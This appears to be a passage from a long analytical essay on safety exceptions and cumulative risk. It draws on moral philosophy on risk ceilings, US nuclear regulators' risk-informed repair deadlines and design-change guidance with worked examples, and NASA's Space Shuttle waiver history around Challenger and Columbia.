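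Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, use ordinary expected utility theory, in which an act's value is the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes, but they cap the total value of lesser goods. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, gives an example of this approach in which killing someone has a value of −10 million and lesser goods together can never be worth more than 1,000. No amount of lesser goods then justifies a risk of killing above 1 in 10,000.

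This explains why some risks are acceptable and others are not, but it doesn't settle whether past acts count. If the ceiling applies to each act, a hundred acts could each carry a risk of almost 1 in 10,000, but if it applies to the whole sequence, their combined risk must stay within that limit. Lee-Stronach considers a donor who cures headaches, where each further cure is worth a little less than the last. If the count restarts with every donation, the donor can make the same cures worth more by paying in instalments, much as a team can get a large exception approved by splitting the request. But if all past acts count, every headache ever cured makes the next cure less valuable, which is absurd.

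Lee-Stronach proposes evaluating acts together when they decide between claims that compete, now or later. Claims that no longer exist don't count. But someone whose claim a donor has repeatedly passed over has a growing complaint, even if different people benefited each time. This draws on Seth Lazar's earlier argument that repeatedly helping the same people can show disrespect to those left out. The parallel for safety exceptions would be a village that has borne the risk of ten repairs for the benefit of customers elsewhere. Those past risks don't make an eleventh repair more dangerous, but it may still be unfair to ask the village to bear the risk of another.

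Barrington objects to the ceiling itself. Suppose the president of a charity is about to save 5 million lives and could save one more by spending an extra dollar. If the total value of saving lives is already close to its ceiling, the extra life is worth less than the dollar. The ceiling makes a good act worse just because it comes late, which is not a good reason. Barrington's alternative is to rule out every option that carries too much risk of violating a duty, then choose the best of those that remain. This resembles a budget followed by a review on the merits. But a filter on single acts would still let through a long series of them, so one must still choose whether to apply it to acts or to sequences.

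Huemer solves the problem by giving up absolute prohibitions. If a wrong has a finite weight W, then a probability p of committing it has weight pW, and enough good can outweigh it. This amounts to weighing risk at a consistent rate. It also removes the inconsistency for unrelated acts, because if each act's benefit exceeds its weighted risk, the total benefit exceeds the total weighted risk. So the problem of the skiers counts against a fixed limit on each act, but not against judging each act at a consistent rate. Absolutists won't accept this solution, but an organisation that grants safety exceptions already trades some risk for other benefits.

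### Small decisions

Even with a fair price for risk, nobody may ever consider the overall result. The economist Kahn described how this happens in markets in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), a hundred consumers each make a small choice, and together these choices lead the market to a large change. The same consumers might not have voted for that change if asked. Kahn blamed "the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose.

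Suppose a company requires two people to check every change to its control software, and over two years forty teams each get permission to use only one. The reviewer of each request considers only that team's deadline and record. By the end, the company has in effect abolished the second check, which it might never have agreed to do if anyone had proposed it. Kahn's argument gives a reason to put the combined change before someone with the authority to accept or reject it, though it doesn't prove that the change is bad, since the company might have voted for it. A budget would put the change before such a person by sending requests to a higher authority once the allowance runs out.

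### Exceptions in force, risk already run and fallible reviewers

The case for ignoring earlier exceptions is weakest when they are still in force, because reviewers need to know about them to calculate the risk of a new one, whether or not the organisation has a risk budget. A cap on total risk is most useful where several exceptions could contribute to the same accident. If the exceptions are unrelated and the risk estimates are good, reviewers can also limit the total by requiring each exception to provide a well-chosen minimum benefit per unit of risk, which makes better use of the allowance.

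Exceptions that have ended don't make the next one more dangerous, so an organisation needs some other reason to count them against it, such as a promise about the year's total risk or fairness to people who keep bearing the risk. Without such a reason, the organisation gains nothing by refusing a worthwhile request because of past exceptions.

Both conclusions depend on reviewers judging risks and benefits correctly. Suppose instead that requesters claim twice the real benefits and reviewers believe them. In the example with five requests, a rule requiring 1.75 units of benefit per unit of risk would then admit all five, for a total risk of 16. A cap would still hold the total to 8, though it might admit the wrong requests. The cap therefore matters more when the requester, human or AI, is persuasive.

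Errors about risk are harder to contain. If reviewers estimate every risk at half its true size, all five requests fit under the cap of 8, and the true total is again 16. But the cap then blocks a sixth request, whereas a price would keep admitting requests as long as they looked good. With a cap, the true total can exceed the limit only by as large a factor as reviewers underestimate the risk.

Reviewers also tend to approve the requests whose risks they have underestimated. Suppose a hundred requests each carry a risk of 3, the limit for a single exception is 2, and a reviewer halves the true risk one time in five. About 20 requests pass, all by mistake, and the ledger shows a total risk of 30 when the true total is 60. If teams may resubmit refused requests to a new reviewer, each request has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts.

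## Risk limits for equipment outages and design changes at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants limit the risk from each safety exception and also track the total risk. One set of rules covers equipment that is temporarily out of service, and another covers permanent changes. Under both, exceeding the limit on a single exception can stop a plant from going ahead with it, while a high total mostly leads to a review.

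### Fixed repair deadlines

A reactor's licence lists the equipment that must be ready for use while the reactor runs. If any of it isn't ready, federal rules require the operator to shut the reactor down or take the remedial steps in the licence. The time limits for those steps, which the NRC calls completion times, come from each plant's original licence or a later amendment. The federal rules set none, according to EPRI's *Risk-Managed Technical Specifications (RMTS) Guidelines* (2006), a draft industry guide.

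The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for approving changes to these deadlines, includes a typical example. When one part of a duplicated system fails, the plant has seven days to restore it. If it misses that deadline, operators have six hours to stop the reactor and 36 hours to bring it to cold shutdown. A completion time is therefore a safety exception that the licence grants in advance, in this case permission to run for seven days without equipment that is normally required.

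A fixed deadline is easy to follow, but it takes little account of what else is broken, so a plant may get the same seven days whether or not an unrelated system is also out of service. A deadline can also force a shutdown when a repair is almost finished, and shutting down and restarting a reactor has risks of its own. As EPRI argued, flexible deadlines could lower a plant's risk partly by avoiding unnecessary changes in its operating state.

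A federal regulation, the Maintenance Rule, already requires plant operators to assess and manage the added risk of a maintenance job before they start it. Configuration risk management means working out the risk of the particular combination of equipment that is out of service, and planning work to keep that risk low. The two-gauge software that Weglian describes is a tool for this.

EPRI's *Review of Current Practices for Configuration Risk Management at Nuclear Power Plants* (2007) reports how 45 plants managed configuration risk. About three-quarters tracked the core damage frequency at each moment. Only 46% used a measure of the probability that accumulates over time, up from 25% in 2003. Sixty percent had no thresholds for action based on accumulated risk or on how long a condition lasted, although many of these plants considered such factors informally.

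### Deadlines calculated from risk

A risk-informed completion time is a repair deadline that the operator calculates from the plant's current condition. Plants with NRC approval may use it to keep running past the ordinary deadline. The method comes from NEI's *Risk Informed Technical Specifications Initiative 4b* (2012), the final guideline of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. In the version that the NRC approved, it works like this:

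1. The clock starts when the equipment goes out of service. The ordinary deadline, or "front stop", still applies unless the operator chooses to calculate a longer one.
2. The operator computes the core damage frequency with everything that is currently out of service, including equipment that isn't officially safety equipment, and subtracts the baseline. The difference shows how fast the outage is adding risk.
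3. The operator finds the time at which the added probability of core damage will reach 1 in a million. From then on, the plant must take compensating measures, such as postponing other risky work or speeding up the repair. If a planned job will clearly last beyond this point, the measures should start as early as is practical.
4. The operator finds the time at which the added probability will reach 1 in 100,000. This is the new deadline, unless it falls more than 30 days after the clock started. In that case the deadline is day 30, which the NRC calls the "back stop".
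5. If the plant's condition changes, the operator repeats the calculation. For a planned change, this must happen beforehand. After an unexpected failure, the operator has 12 hours, or the length of the ordinary deadline if that is shorter.
6. If the deadline passes before the repair is finished, the operator must shut the reactor down in the same way as after a missed ordinary deadline.

The operator makes the same calculation for a large early release, an accident in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate. The limits for such a release are ten times lower, and the earlier of the two deadlines applies.

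The baseline in step 2 is a plant with no equipment out of service for testing or maintenance, as in the NRC's calculation for temporary permissions. All 45 plants in EPRI's survey used this baseline.

Another rule limits how dangerous the plant may be at any one moment. Operators may not choose to enter a condition that raises the core damage frequency above 1 in 1,000 per year. Without this rule, a plant could run at many times that rate for a few hours and still stay under the limit of 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 1,000 per year, the plant would reach that limit in less than four days.

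Operators also normally cannot use a calculated deadline when a system can no longer do its job. If one half of a two-part system is broken, the operator may calculate a longer repair deadline. If both halves are broken, the plant must follow the ordinary rules, even if the calculated risk is low. This restriction rules out the worst outcome in the example of two missing backups without relying on a risk estimate. A few licences may allow exceptions, since NRC inspectors have instructions for plants whose programmes include a loss of function under extra constraints.

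When a component breaks unexpectedly, its identical counterpart may have the same fault. If the operator hasn't finished checking for this by the ordinary deadline, it must either assume in the calculation that the counterpart is more likely to fail or take further measures to protect the equipment that still works.

### An outage with a second failure

Suppose a pump with an ordinary deadline of three days breaks, and running the plant without it adds 0.2 in a million to the probability of core damage each day. The added probability reaches 1 in a million on day 5, when the compensating measures must begin. It would reach 10 in a million (1 in 100,000) on day 50, but the 30-day ceiling comes first. The deadline is therefore day 30, when the outage will have added 6 in a million.

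On day 10, a valve in another system fails. With both the pump and the valve out, the plant adds 2 in a million of risk each day. The first ten days used 2 of the allowed 10 in a million, and the remaining 8 will last four days at the new rate, so the deadline moves from day 30 to day 14.

| Day | Event | Added risk so far (in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pump fails | 0 |
| 3 | The ordinary deadline passes | 0.6 |
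| 5 | Compensating measures begin | 1 |
| 10 | The valve fails | 2 |
| 14 | The new deadline arrives | 10 |

The valve's failure does not restart the clock. If it did, the plant would get a new allowance of 10 in a million on day 10 and could run until day 15, only one day longer. But the next failure would bring another allowance, and a plant where something broke every few days might never have to shut down.

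Operators can also use the calculation to decide what to repair first. If they fix the valve on day 12, the outage will have added 6 in a million. The pump alone adds 0.2 a day, so the remaining 4 would last another 20 days, until day 32. The 30-day ceiling therefore sets the deadline again.

These deadlines depend on the accuracy of the risk model. The NRC argues that most uncertainties have little effect on changes to repair deadlines, because they tend to affect the risk figures with and without the outage in a similar way. An error that adds the same amount to both figures does cancel out when the operator subtracts one from the other. But if the plant loses grid power twice as often as the model assumes, and all the accidents in question start with a loss of grid power, both figures should be doubled, and so should the difference. In the example, the plant would actually have used 4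 in a million by day 10 and would reach the limit a day and a half later, not four days later.

The 30-day ceiling gives some protection against such errors because it doesn't depend on the model. At the NRC analyst's rough rate of 0.12 in a million per day, the broken generator at Palo Verde would have taken about 81 days to add 1 in 100,000 to the risk. The risk calculation alone would have allowed all 57 days that the reactor ran under case-by-case review, but the ceiling would have stopped it after 30 unless the owner got separate permission.

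### Adding up the outages in a year

Everything out of service during one outage counts against the same allowance, which makes it a small cumulative budget. But the next outage starts with a new allowance. If a plant has three outages like the one in the example in a single year, and each lasts until its deadline, each complies with the limit, but together they add 30 in a million to the probability of core damage.

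The programme includes a separate review of cumulative risk. At least once per refuelling cycle, and at least every 24 months, the operator adds up the risk from all the extended outages and converts it into a yearly average. The NRC expects this average to stay below 10 in a million per year. The plant's total core damage frequency should also stay below 100 in a million per year.

The operator counts only the time after the ordinary deadline. In the example, the first three days added 0.6 in a million, so the operator counts 9.4 in a million for each outage. The total for all three is 28.2 in a million, still almost three times the guideline. But a plant that finished every repair an hour before the ordinary deadline would have nothing to count, however many repairs it made. The imaginary ledger for Palo Verde had the same gap.

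If the total exceeds the guideline, the operator must act to bring future risk back within it, for example by doing more repairs while the reactor is shut down for refuelling or by replacing a pump that keeps breaking. But the high total doesn't automatically block the next extension. A fourth outage in the same year could again add a risk of up to 10 in a million, and it might be reviewed only after it ended.

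NRC inspectors check accumulated risk over 52 weeks, according to the agency's instructions for this work, *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026). A plant with two full outages in one year and none in the next would exceed the guideline in the first year, with a risk of 18.8 in a million, but its two-year average would meet the guideline.

### Permanent changes

A plant's owner may also want to change the design or the licence permanently, for instance to test a pump every six months instead of every three. The NRC judges the risk of such requests under Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*. The current version dates from 2018, and the inspectors' instructions of September 2026 still cite it.

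Under the guide, a change should comply with the regulations unless the owner requests an exemption. It should leave the plant with several layers of defence and enough safety margin, and any increase in risk should be small. The owner should also monitor the effects. A change with a tiny calculated risk can therefore still fail these criteria because it removes a layer of defence.

To decide whether an increase is small, the NRC looks at both the increase and the plant's total core damage frequency. The guide divides the possible combinations into three regions:

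| Region | Increase in core damage frequency (in a million per year) | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| III | Less than 1 | The increase is very small, and the NRC will consider it without a calculation of the plant's total |
| II | 1 to 10 | The NRC will consider it only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 100 |
| I | More than 10 | The NRC would not normally consider it |

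A change that lowers the core damage frequency meets this part of the test. Parallel limits for large early releases are ten times lower. If there are signs that a plant's total core damage frequency is well above 100 in a million per year, the owner should look for ways to reduce it, even if the proposed increase is very small.

These limits derive from safety goals that the NRC's commissioners adopted in 1986, under which nuclear power should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks that the public faces. Core damage frequency stands in for the risk of dying of cancer years after an accident, and the frequency of large early releases for the risk of dying soon after one. The 0.1% figure is somewhat arbitrary, but the limits are connected to the harm that they are meant to prevent.

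In theory, the NRC could let owners drop any measure that does little to reduce risk or costs more than it is worth, as long as the measure isn't needed for adequate protection, the level of safety that the law requires regardless of cost. It chose to allow only small increases in risk because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep turning up, even in a mature industry. Keeping plants safer than the legal minimum leaves a margin for risks that nobody has found yet. This is a good reason to have a cap even when every request looks worthwhile and reviewers have assessed each one correctly.

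### Boundaries without a sharp edge

The NRC deliberately blurs the boundaries between the regions. The guide's charts show them as shading that gets darker, and the NRC's technical staff and managers examine a request more closely the nearer it is to a boundary. The numbers are approximate because risk assessments are often too uncertain to show which side of a line a plant is on. The NRC therefore does not automatically approve an increase of 9 in a million or reject one of 11 in a million.

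Blurring the limit is a sensible answer to the complaint that a 27% risk can't be acceptable if a 28% risk is forbidden. It works for permanent changes because specialists have months to consider them. A repair deadline needs a sharp limit, since operators with a broken pump must know exactly when to start shutting down. The drawback is that the guide gives reviewers more discretion, which an owner with a persuasive case may be able to exploit.

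### Twelve very small changes

Suppose an owner asks for twelve permanent changes over several years, and each would raise the core damage frequency by 0.9 in a million per year. Each increase counts as very small because it is below 1 in a million per year. Together, they add 10.8 in a million per year, an increase the NRC would not normally have considered if the owner had asked for all twelve changes in one package.

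The guide has no rule that refuses the twelfth request. It does tell owners to keep track of the cumulative effect of their changes, and it tells the NRC's staff to consider that effect in their decision. Section C.6.3.2, on cumulative risks, explains what this involves. Ideally, the plant's risk model should already include the effects of earlier changes. With a new request, the owner should also submit a record of the changes that went to the NRC for approval. For each one, the record should contain:

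- the calculated change in the frequencies of core damage and large early releases, and the equipment and procedures affected
- any arguments for the change that did not rest on numbers
- any compensating measures or other commitments that helped to justify it
- the results of monitoring, where there was any, and how the owner has used them.

The owner may also list earlier changes that made the plant safer. One purpose of the record is to show that the owner uses risk assessment to reduce risk as well as to justify increases. Another is to help the NRC notice trends.

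So by the twelfth request, the reviewer should have a ledger showing eleven earlier increases totaling 9.9 in a million per year. The reviewer can ask whether the owner could make the change with less risk, or whether the benefit is worth it. Approving the request may be reasonable if other improvements have lowered the plant's risk by 20 in a million, but the reviewer has a good reason to refuse if the plant has made none. The guide leaves this to judgment, and because regulatory guides aren't binding, an owner may propose a different method.

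The list of affected equipment can also help the reviewer notice changes that weaken defences against the same accident, which the total of 10.8 would not show. An updated risk model would show them too, if it includes the connection between them. But updating the model after each approval means the next increase is measured from a higher baseline, so the ledger has to keep listing the earlier increases.

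The Columbia plant's request to allow longer generator repairs went through this kind of review. The NRC thus reviews permanent changes case by case, and it considers the running total of the risk they add but sets no cap on that total.

### How widely plants use calculated deadlines

The programme for calculated repair deadlines spread slowly. The NRC approved the method in 2007, and a standard application for plants became available in 2012. In November 2016 the NRC suspended its approval of that application because of concerns that arose while staff were reviewing individual plants' requests. A revised version followed in 2018.

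Most of the industry has since joined. By the end of September 2025, owners had applied to use the programme at 71 reactors, according to the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. The NRC had approved 65 of these applications and was still reviewing the other six. The United States has about 95 working reactors, so owners can now calculate their own repair deadlines at more than two-thirds of them.

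The number of approvals doesn't show how much risk the programme adds. Measuring that would require knowing how often plants extend their deadlines, how long the extensions last and how close the yearly risk totals come to 10 in a million. Operators have to calculate these totals, but the NRC's report to Congress gives only the number of applications. Publishing the totals for each reactor would be easy and would provide the best evidence on whether the separate review is enough.

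### The safety record since 2000

The evidence about the safety of American reactors as a whole is better. King (2026) reviewed the record from 2000 to 2024 in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. The annual number of accident precursors fell by about 60%. These are events, such as a loss of grid power or a serious equipment failure, that could have been a step towards core damage. Since 2020, reactors have had about half as many emergency shutdowns per year as in 2000 to 2004, despite a slight rise near the end of the period. Inspection findings of more than very low safety significance have been about 70% less frequent since 2015 than before, although part of this drop comes from a change in how the NRC rates security problems.

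This shows that reactors can become safer while their owners use risk calculations to relax some requirements, but not that the calculations caused the improvement. Most plants adopted calculated repair deadlines only after 2018, when much of the improvement had already happened. King attributes much of the fall in serious findings to modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous. The fall in precursors might have been larger or smaller without the programme, and nobody has compared plants that joined early with similar plants that joined late.

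The absence of a core damage accident is even weaker evidence. From 2000 to 2024, American reactors ran for roughly 2,500 reactor-years without one. If every reactor had a core damage frequency of 100 in a million per year, the most that the guide normally accepts when a plant asks for a small increase, the expected number of accidents in that time would be 0.25, and the chance of having none would be about 78%. If the frequency were ten times lower, the chance would be about 98%. A clean record is likely at either frequency, so it can't be used to check the risk estimates, which makes the accuracy of the models very important.

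### Checking the models and the ledgers

A risk model that was correct when the NRC approved it can become wrong as the plant changes. Until recently, the NRC had no inspection to check whether approved models were still accurate. To decide what an inspection should cover, its staff made eight voluntary visits to plants that used risk-based programmes. They concluded that the plants generally maintained their models adequately, but they also found weak documentation and too much reliance on what individual engineers knew. Most plants had a clear process for telling the modellers about design changes, but news about operations and maintenance often reached them informally. In some cases, analysts had left equipment failures out of the data without a good reason, or the model omitted a way something could fail.

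Such omissions matter for a ledger because they usually make the risk look too small. If a pump has failed four times and the analysts discard two of the failures, the pump's failure rate in the model will be roughly half what it should be, and every deadline that depends on the pump will allow too much time. The person who calculates the deadline may do so correctly and have no way of noticing the error.

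The inspection instructions that took effect on 1 September 2026 cover the models as well as the calculations. At a site with two reactors, inspectors examine at least 12 cases of maintenance or urgent repair a year, which takes 75 to 125 hours. If the operator has used a calculated deadline, they may check several things:

- The baseline has nothing out for maintenance. Inspectors can confirm this by searching the model's list of failure combinations for maintenance terms.
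- The system can still do its job without the broken equipment.
- Equipment that the calculation treats as available really is available. The instructions suggest walking through the plant to look.
- If the operator claims that officially inoperable equipment can still do part of its work, there is a sound technical reason for it.
- The operator has added up the risk of time spent beyond ordinary deadlines over 52 weeks.

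Inspectors needn't spend much time on an outage whose calculated risk is less than a tenth of the thresholds. They should give priority to calculations with new methods or changed assumptions. This is a reasonable way to use limited time, but it uses the calculated risk to decide which calculations to check. If a model leaves out an important failure, outages assessed with it may look too safe to inspect. The separate checks on the models reduce this danger.

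The NRC may also inspect plants less. In February 2026, King asked the agency's commissioners to approve changes that, together with others already approved, would cut direct inspection hours by 38%. A typical site with two reactors currently gets about 2,012 hours a year. King argues that the industry's improved record justifies the cut and that at least two inspectors would still work at each plant. The argument has some force for problems that show up in the record, such as emergency shutdowns, but it is weaker for calculated deadlines, because an operator who underestimates the risk of an outage will almost always get through it without an accident.

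### Violations that nobody asked to keep

Both programmes draw attention to a risk when equipment goes out of service or an owner asks to change the licence. A plant that has been breaking a rule for years may never trigger either review, a criticism Lochbaum made of fire protection in 2013.

In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of many safety systems at once. The NRC then adopted rules meant to stop a single fire from disabling both a safety system and its backup. Decades later, dozens of reactors still did not comply. Lochbaum objected that the NRC demanded a careful analysis when an owner asked for one limited departure from the rules, but tolerated these much longer departures without the same analysis.

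The NRC maintained that the reactors were safe in the meantime. Their owners had taken compensating measures, such as patrols to look for fires, and were either correcting the problems or moving to a newer standard that allows plants to base fire protection on risk calculations.

The reply addresses whether the plants were safe enough on a given day, but not how much risk accumulated. Patrols can find a fire early, and a missing cable barrier matters only if there is a fire in that room. Suppose that, even with patrols, the missing barriers at a plant add 5 in a million per year to its core damage frequency. After two years they will have added 10 in a million to the probability of core damage, as much as the limit for a single extended repair, and after 20 years they will have added 100 in a million. For a pump under the repair programme, the 30-day ceiling would have forced a decision.

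However, an increase of 5 in a million per year falls in Region II. If the owner had asked to leave the barriers out permanently, the NRC might have agreed, provided the plant's total risk was low enough and it still had adequate layers of defence. So the risk may have been acceptable, but the NRC accepted it for years without making the comparison it would have required if the owner had asked.

The newer fire standard closes part of this gap, because plants that adopt it need a fire risk model that matches the actual plant. The programme for calculated repair deadlines also requires operators to include fires. A missing barrier should then raise the plant's total core damage frequency, where a reviewer can see it. But the added risk would be part of the baseline, so it would not appear as an increase in any later request. The ledger would need an entry for every known violation from the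 day someone finds it, whether or not the owner has asked for an exception, to capture this risk.

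## Waivers in spaceflight and aviation

Nuclear plants can add up the risk from their safety exceptions because each plant has a model that measures the risk from a broken pump and a missing cable barrier on the same scale. NASA granted thousands of waivers for the Space Shuttle and recorded them in a database, but it made no office responsible for calculating their combined risk.

### The critical items list

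NASA's contractors examined the Shuttle's hardware part by part. For each part they listed the ways it could fail and the worst that each failure could do. After the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986, a committee of outside engineers reviewed this process in the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), which gives the categories:

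| Criticality | Worst effect of a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of life or of the vehicle |
| 1R | The same, for hardware with a backup |
| 2 | Loss of the mission |
| 2R | The same, for hardware with a backup |
| 3 | Anything less serious |

Hardware in the first four categories went on the critical items list if it did not meet NASA's design rules. Those rules required flight systems to stay safe after a failure and to have backups that crews or technicians could check. NASA then had to redesign the part or approve a waiver to fly it unchanged. The analysis left out software and the Shuttle's main structure.

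A waiver stayed in force until somebody removed it, unlike Palo Verde's permission to run on one generator, which lasted 21 days. Some waivers were unavoidable, because a spacecraft can't carry a spare of everything. A member of the board that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Columbia told TIME (2003) that many waivers were legitimate and every launch would have some, but others were "things you've learned to live with".

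### How NASA decided on waivers

The engineers responsible for a part usually wrote the case for keeping it, called a retention rationale, based on its design, tests, inspections and failure history. A board for that section of the Shuttle reviewed the rationale first, then a board for the whole programme. The National Research Council committee found no formal criteria for accepting or rejecting a rationale. In the meetings the committee audited, nobody made a formal decision, and the waiver went through if the discussion produced no further work for anyone.

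The committee also thought that the rationales leaned toward showing that a design was safe. The December 1982 rationale for the solid rocket motor, whose seals later failed on Challenger, cited 18 motors without a failure and 1,076 successful tests of joints on an older rocket, the Titan III. It left out the differences between the two designs and the seal erosion that engineers had already seen on both. Nobody updated it when later flights showed more damage. The 18 successes were also weak evidence, because a run that long would happen 15% of the time even if each motor had a one in ten chance of failing.

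NASA's instructions treated every Criticality 1 item alike because each could destroy the Shuttle. The committee wanted NASA to rank the items by how likely each was to fail and how likely that failure was to end in disaster. Before Challenger, 56 Criticality 1 failures had occurred during flight on the orbiter (the part of the Shuttle that carries the crew), and none had its documented worst-case effect. The committee pointed out that a risk model of a nuclear plant may contain several million sequences leading to a core melt, of which five to ten make up 90% of the risk. Managers who give every sequence equal time will spend almost none of it on those few.

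NASA also granted temporary waivers on the day of a launch. Launch commit criteria were the conditions that had to hold before the Shuttle could lift off, and managers waived an average of two per launch. The committee proposed that nobody should be able to waive most of these criteria, and that a short separate list should set out which ones managers could waive, in what circumstances, and who would decide. This proposal is stricter than a budget and requires no estimate of risk when someone requests a waiver. It only works for criteria that NASA would be willing to cancel a launch over every time they are not met.

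### What launch managers could see

In 1999, an engine problem on shuttle flight STS-93 led NASA to order another review. NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) found that more than 500 waivers had applied to that flight, many of them dating from 1988. The list of waivers and deviations ran to 350 pages. NASA rarely looked at a waiver again after granting it.

The waivers also didn't come up at the Flight Readiness Review, where managers decide whether a Shuttle is ready to launch, because a board had already approved them. When the team asked how senior managers made sure that critical waivers weren't compromising safety, the programme replied that it made no summary charts and that the details were in the database. Each waiver had gone through a review, but the people accepting the risk of the launch didn't see them together.

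The engine problem shows that even this long record had gaps. A pin that technicians had used to repair one of the engine's liquid oxygen injectors came out in flight and ruptured part of the nozzle. Pins had come out 19 times before without rupturing the nozzle, so engineers regarded the repair as routine. The team put the chance of a pin coming out at about one in ten, but only three of the ten cases it traced were in the problem-reporting system. It also searched the 350 pages for a waiver that allowed the engine to fly without a test firing after the repair, and found none.

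A list of parts can also hide shared causes of failure. The team counted 76 places on the orbiter where the wiring compromised the backups. At six of them, wiring damage in that place alone would have shut down all three main engines.

### Thousands of waivers and no total

Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, after a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives these figures for the critical items list:

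- 5,396 hazards in total
- 4,222 of these in Criticality 1 or 1R
- 3,233 of those with waivers.

NASA had not reviewed more than 36% of these waivers in ten years, which comes to at least 1,160.

More importantly, the board found that no office or person in the programme's management was responsible for preparing a risk assessment that combined the Shuttle's subsystems. From 2001, the programme no longer required Boeing, which did the hazard analysis, to look at the Shuttle as a whole. The database had a section for waivers, but only the most expert users could get much useful information from it.

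The National Research Council committee had already identified this problem in 1988, when it found that NASA's analyses concentrated on single failures and neglected combinations of failures in different systems. It recommended an analysis of the whole Shuttle and a probabilistic risk assessment. By 2000 NASA was developing a model of this kind, but its assessment team advised caution in using it, partly because the model lacked good ways to represent human error and common-cause failures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that in two decades NASA had made little or no progress towards an integrated, independent and detailed analysis.

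A hypothetical calculation shows why the total mattered. If each of the 3,233 waivers added an independent 1 in 1,000,000 chance of losing the Shuttle on a flight, together they would add about 0.3%, and at 1 in 100,000 each, they would add 3.2%. An engineer reviewing one valve could hardly tell the two individual risks apart, and both would look tiny. But NASA lost two Shuttles in its first 113 flights, a rate of 1.8%, which is well above the first total and well below the second.

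### Why the published counts differ

Newspapers and official reports give very different numbers of Shuttle waivers. Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, and Malik (2005), in *Independent Safety Group Tackles Launch Waivers for Discovery's Flight*, both report that there were about 6,000 before Columbia's last launch. The figures differ mainly because people were counting different things:

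| Source | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| National Research Council | 2,369, later about 4,686 | Criticality 1 and 1R items before Challenger and in late 1987 |
| NASA's assessment team | More than 500 | Waivers on one flight in 1999 |
| Columbia Accident Investigation Board | 3,233 | Waivers for Criticality 1 and 1R items in 2003 |
| Kelly | 1,672 | Waivers of accepted flaws in critical systems at Columbia's last launch |
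| Kelly and Malik | About 6,000 | All waivers of engineering and safety requirements in 2003 |

The figure of 6,000 is larger than the board's because it includes waivers of requirements that had nothing to do with critical parts. One type of problem could also produce hundreds of separate waivers. The figure of 1,672 is harder to reconcile with the others. Kelly describes it as twice the number when Challenger exploded, which implies about 836 then, but the National Research Council counted 2,369 critical items at the time. The newspaper was probably using a narrower definition.

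The count could also change a lot while the Shuttle stayed much the same. After Challenger, according to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP), which advises NASA on safety, the agency cancelled every waiver and granted new ones only after careful analysis. Meanwhile, the number of Criticality 1 and 1R items almost doubled. The new analysis found some failures that engineers had missed, but NASA had also begun counting identical components separately and including pressure vessels. The number for the main engines' pumps and turbines rose from 8 to 67. The National Research Council committee worried that the public would think the Shuttle had become more dangerous when NASA had made it safer.

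### The review after Columbia

In the two years after the accident, NASA reviewed all its waivers and cut them from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Kelly reports that hundreds were for faulty parts that no longer flew. Others were for equipment that NASA had redesigned or removed, and some were duplicates. The trade-press article *Backstop* reports about 300 waivers for Discovery, the next Shuttle to fly.

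Wayne Hale, the programme's deputy manager, gave Malik examples of the clutter. A rule from the 1970s required a waiver for every piece of flight equipment that emitted electromagnetic interference, which even a wristwatch does. While NASA was preparing Discovery in 2005, engineers brought Hale 25 waivers for minor issues. One was required because an engineer had wiped a smudge off a seal with a cloth before asking the hardware's designers.

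Kelly describes the result as 90% fewer known problems, but cancelling the waiver for a part that no longer flies doesn't make the Shuttle any safer. Suppose 5,500 of 6,000 waivers add no risk, 490 each add a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of disaster per flight, and ten each add 1 in 1,000. The total risk is about 1.05% per flight. Deleting the 5,500 waivers would leave that total unchanged, whereas fixing the ten serious problems would remove 95% of the risk but only 0.2% of the waivers.

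NASA's final return-to-flight plan (2007) reports that Discovery's fuel tank shed several unexpectedly large pieces of foam on the next flight, in July 2005. They came off at a point in the ascent when they posed little risk to the orbiter. Foam loss, the hazard that had destroyed Columbia, remained even though the number of waivers had fallen by more than 90%.

The clean-up was still useful because it made regular review practical. To review every waiver once every two years, NASA would have had to look at 58 a week when there were 6,000, but only five a week with 500. Hale also wanted each true safety waiver on Discovery's flight to have a plan for eventually removing it, which most of the 6,000 had lacked. But if NASA had set a cap of 500 and rewarded managers for meeting it, they could have combined a hundred waivers into one without fixing anything.

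### The case for an independent authority

Before Columbia, the Shuttle programme set its own technical requirements and granted its own waivers, and it was also responsible for cost and schedule. The programme provided most of the funding for the safety staff who were supposed to check its work. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and had to assess his own activities.

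The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a separate technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive technical standards. It would also analyse hazards across the whole Shuttle, study trends in risk, and independently verify that each flight was ready to launch.

The board based its case partly on the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which grants few waivers and doesn't let programme managers loosen a requirement without outside approval. It also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks rockets for the Air Force. Launches with these checks failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The two groups may also have differed in their rockets, budgets and experience, so the checks may not explain the whole difference.

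The National Research Council committee had taken a different view in 1988. It thought the managers who ran the Shuttle had to be responsible for its risks, because only they could weigh safety against the programme's goals and change how the Shuttle was designed or flown. Safety offices should assess the risks and check that managers had controlled them. This is a good argument, since an authority that gains nothing from a launch may refuse reasonable waivers. But the committee also wanted an independent evaluation of the rationale for each waiver, and the record between 1988 and 2003 suggests that advice wasn't enough when the programme could approve its own exceptions.

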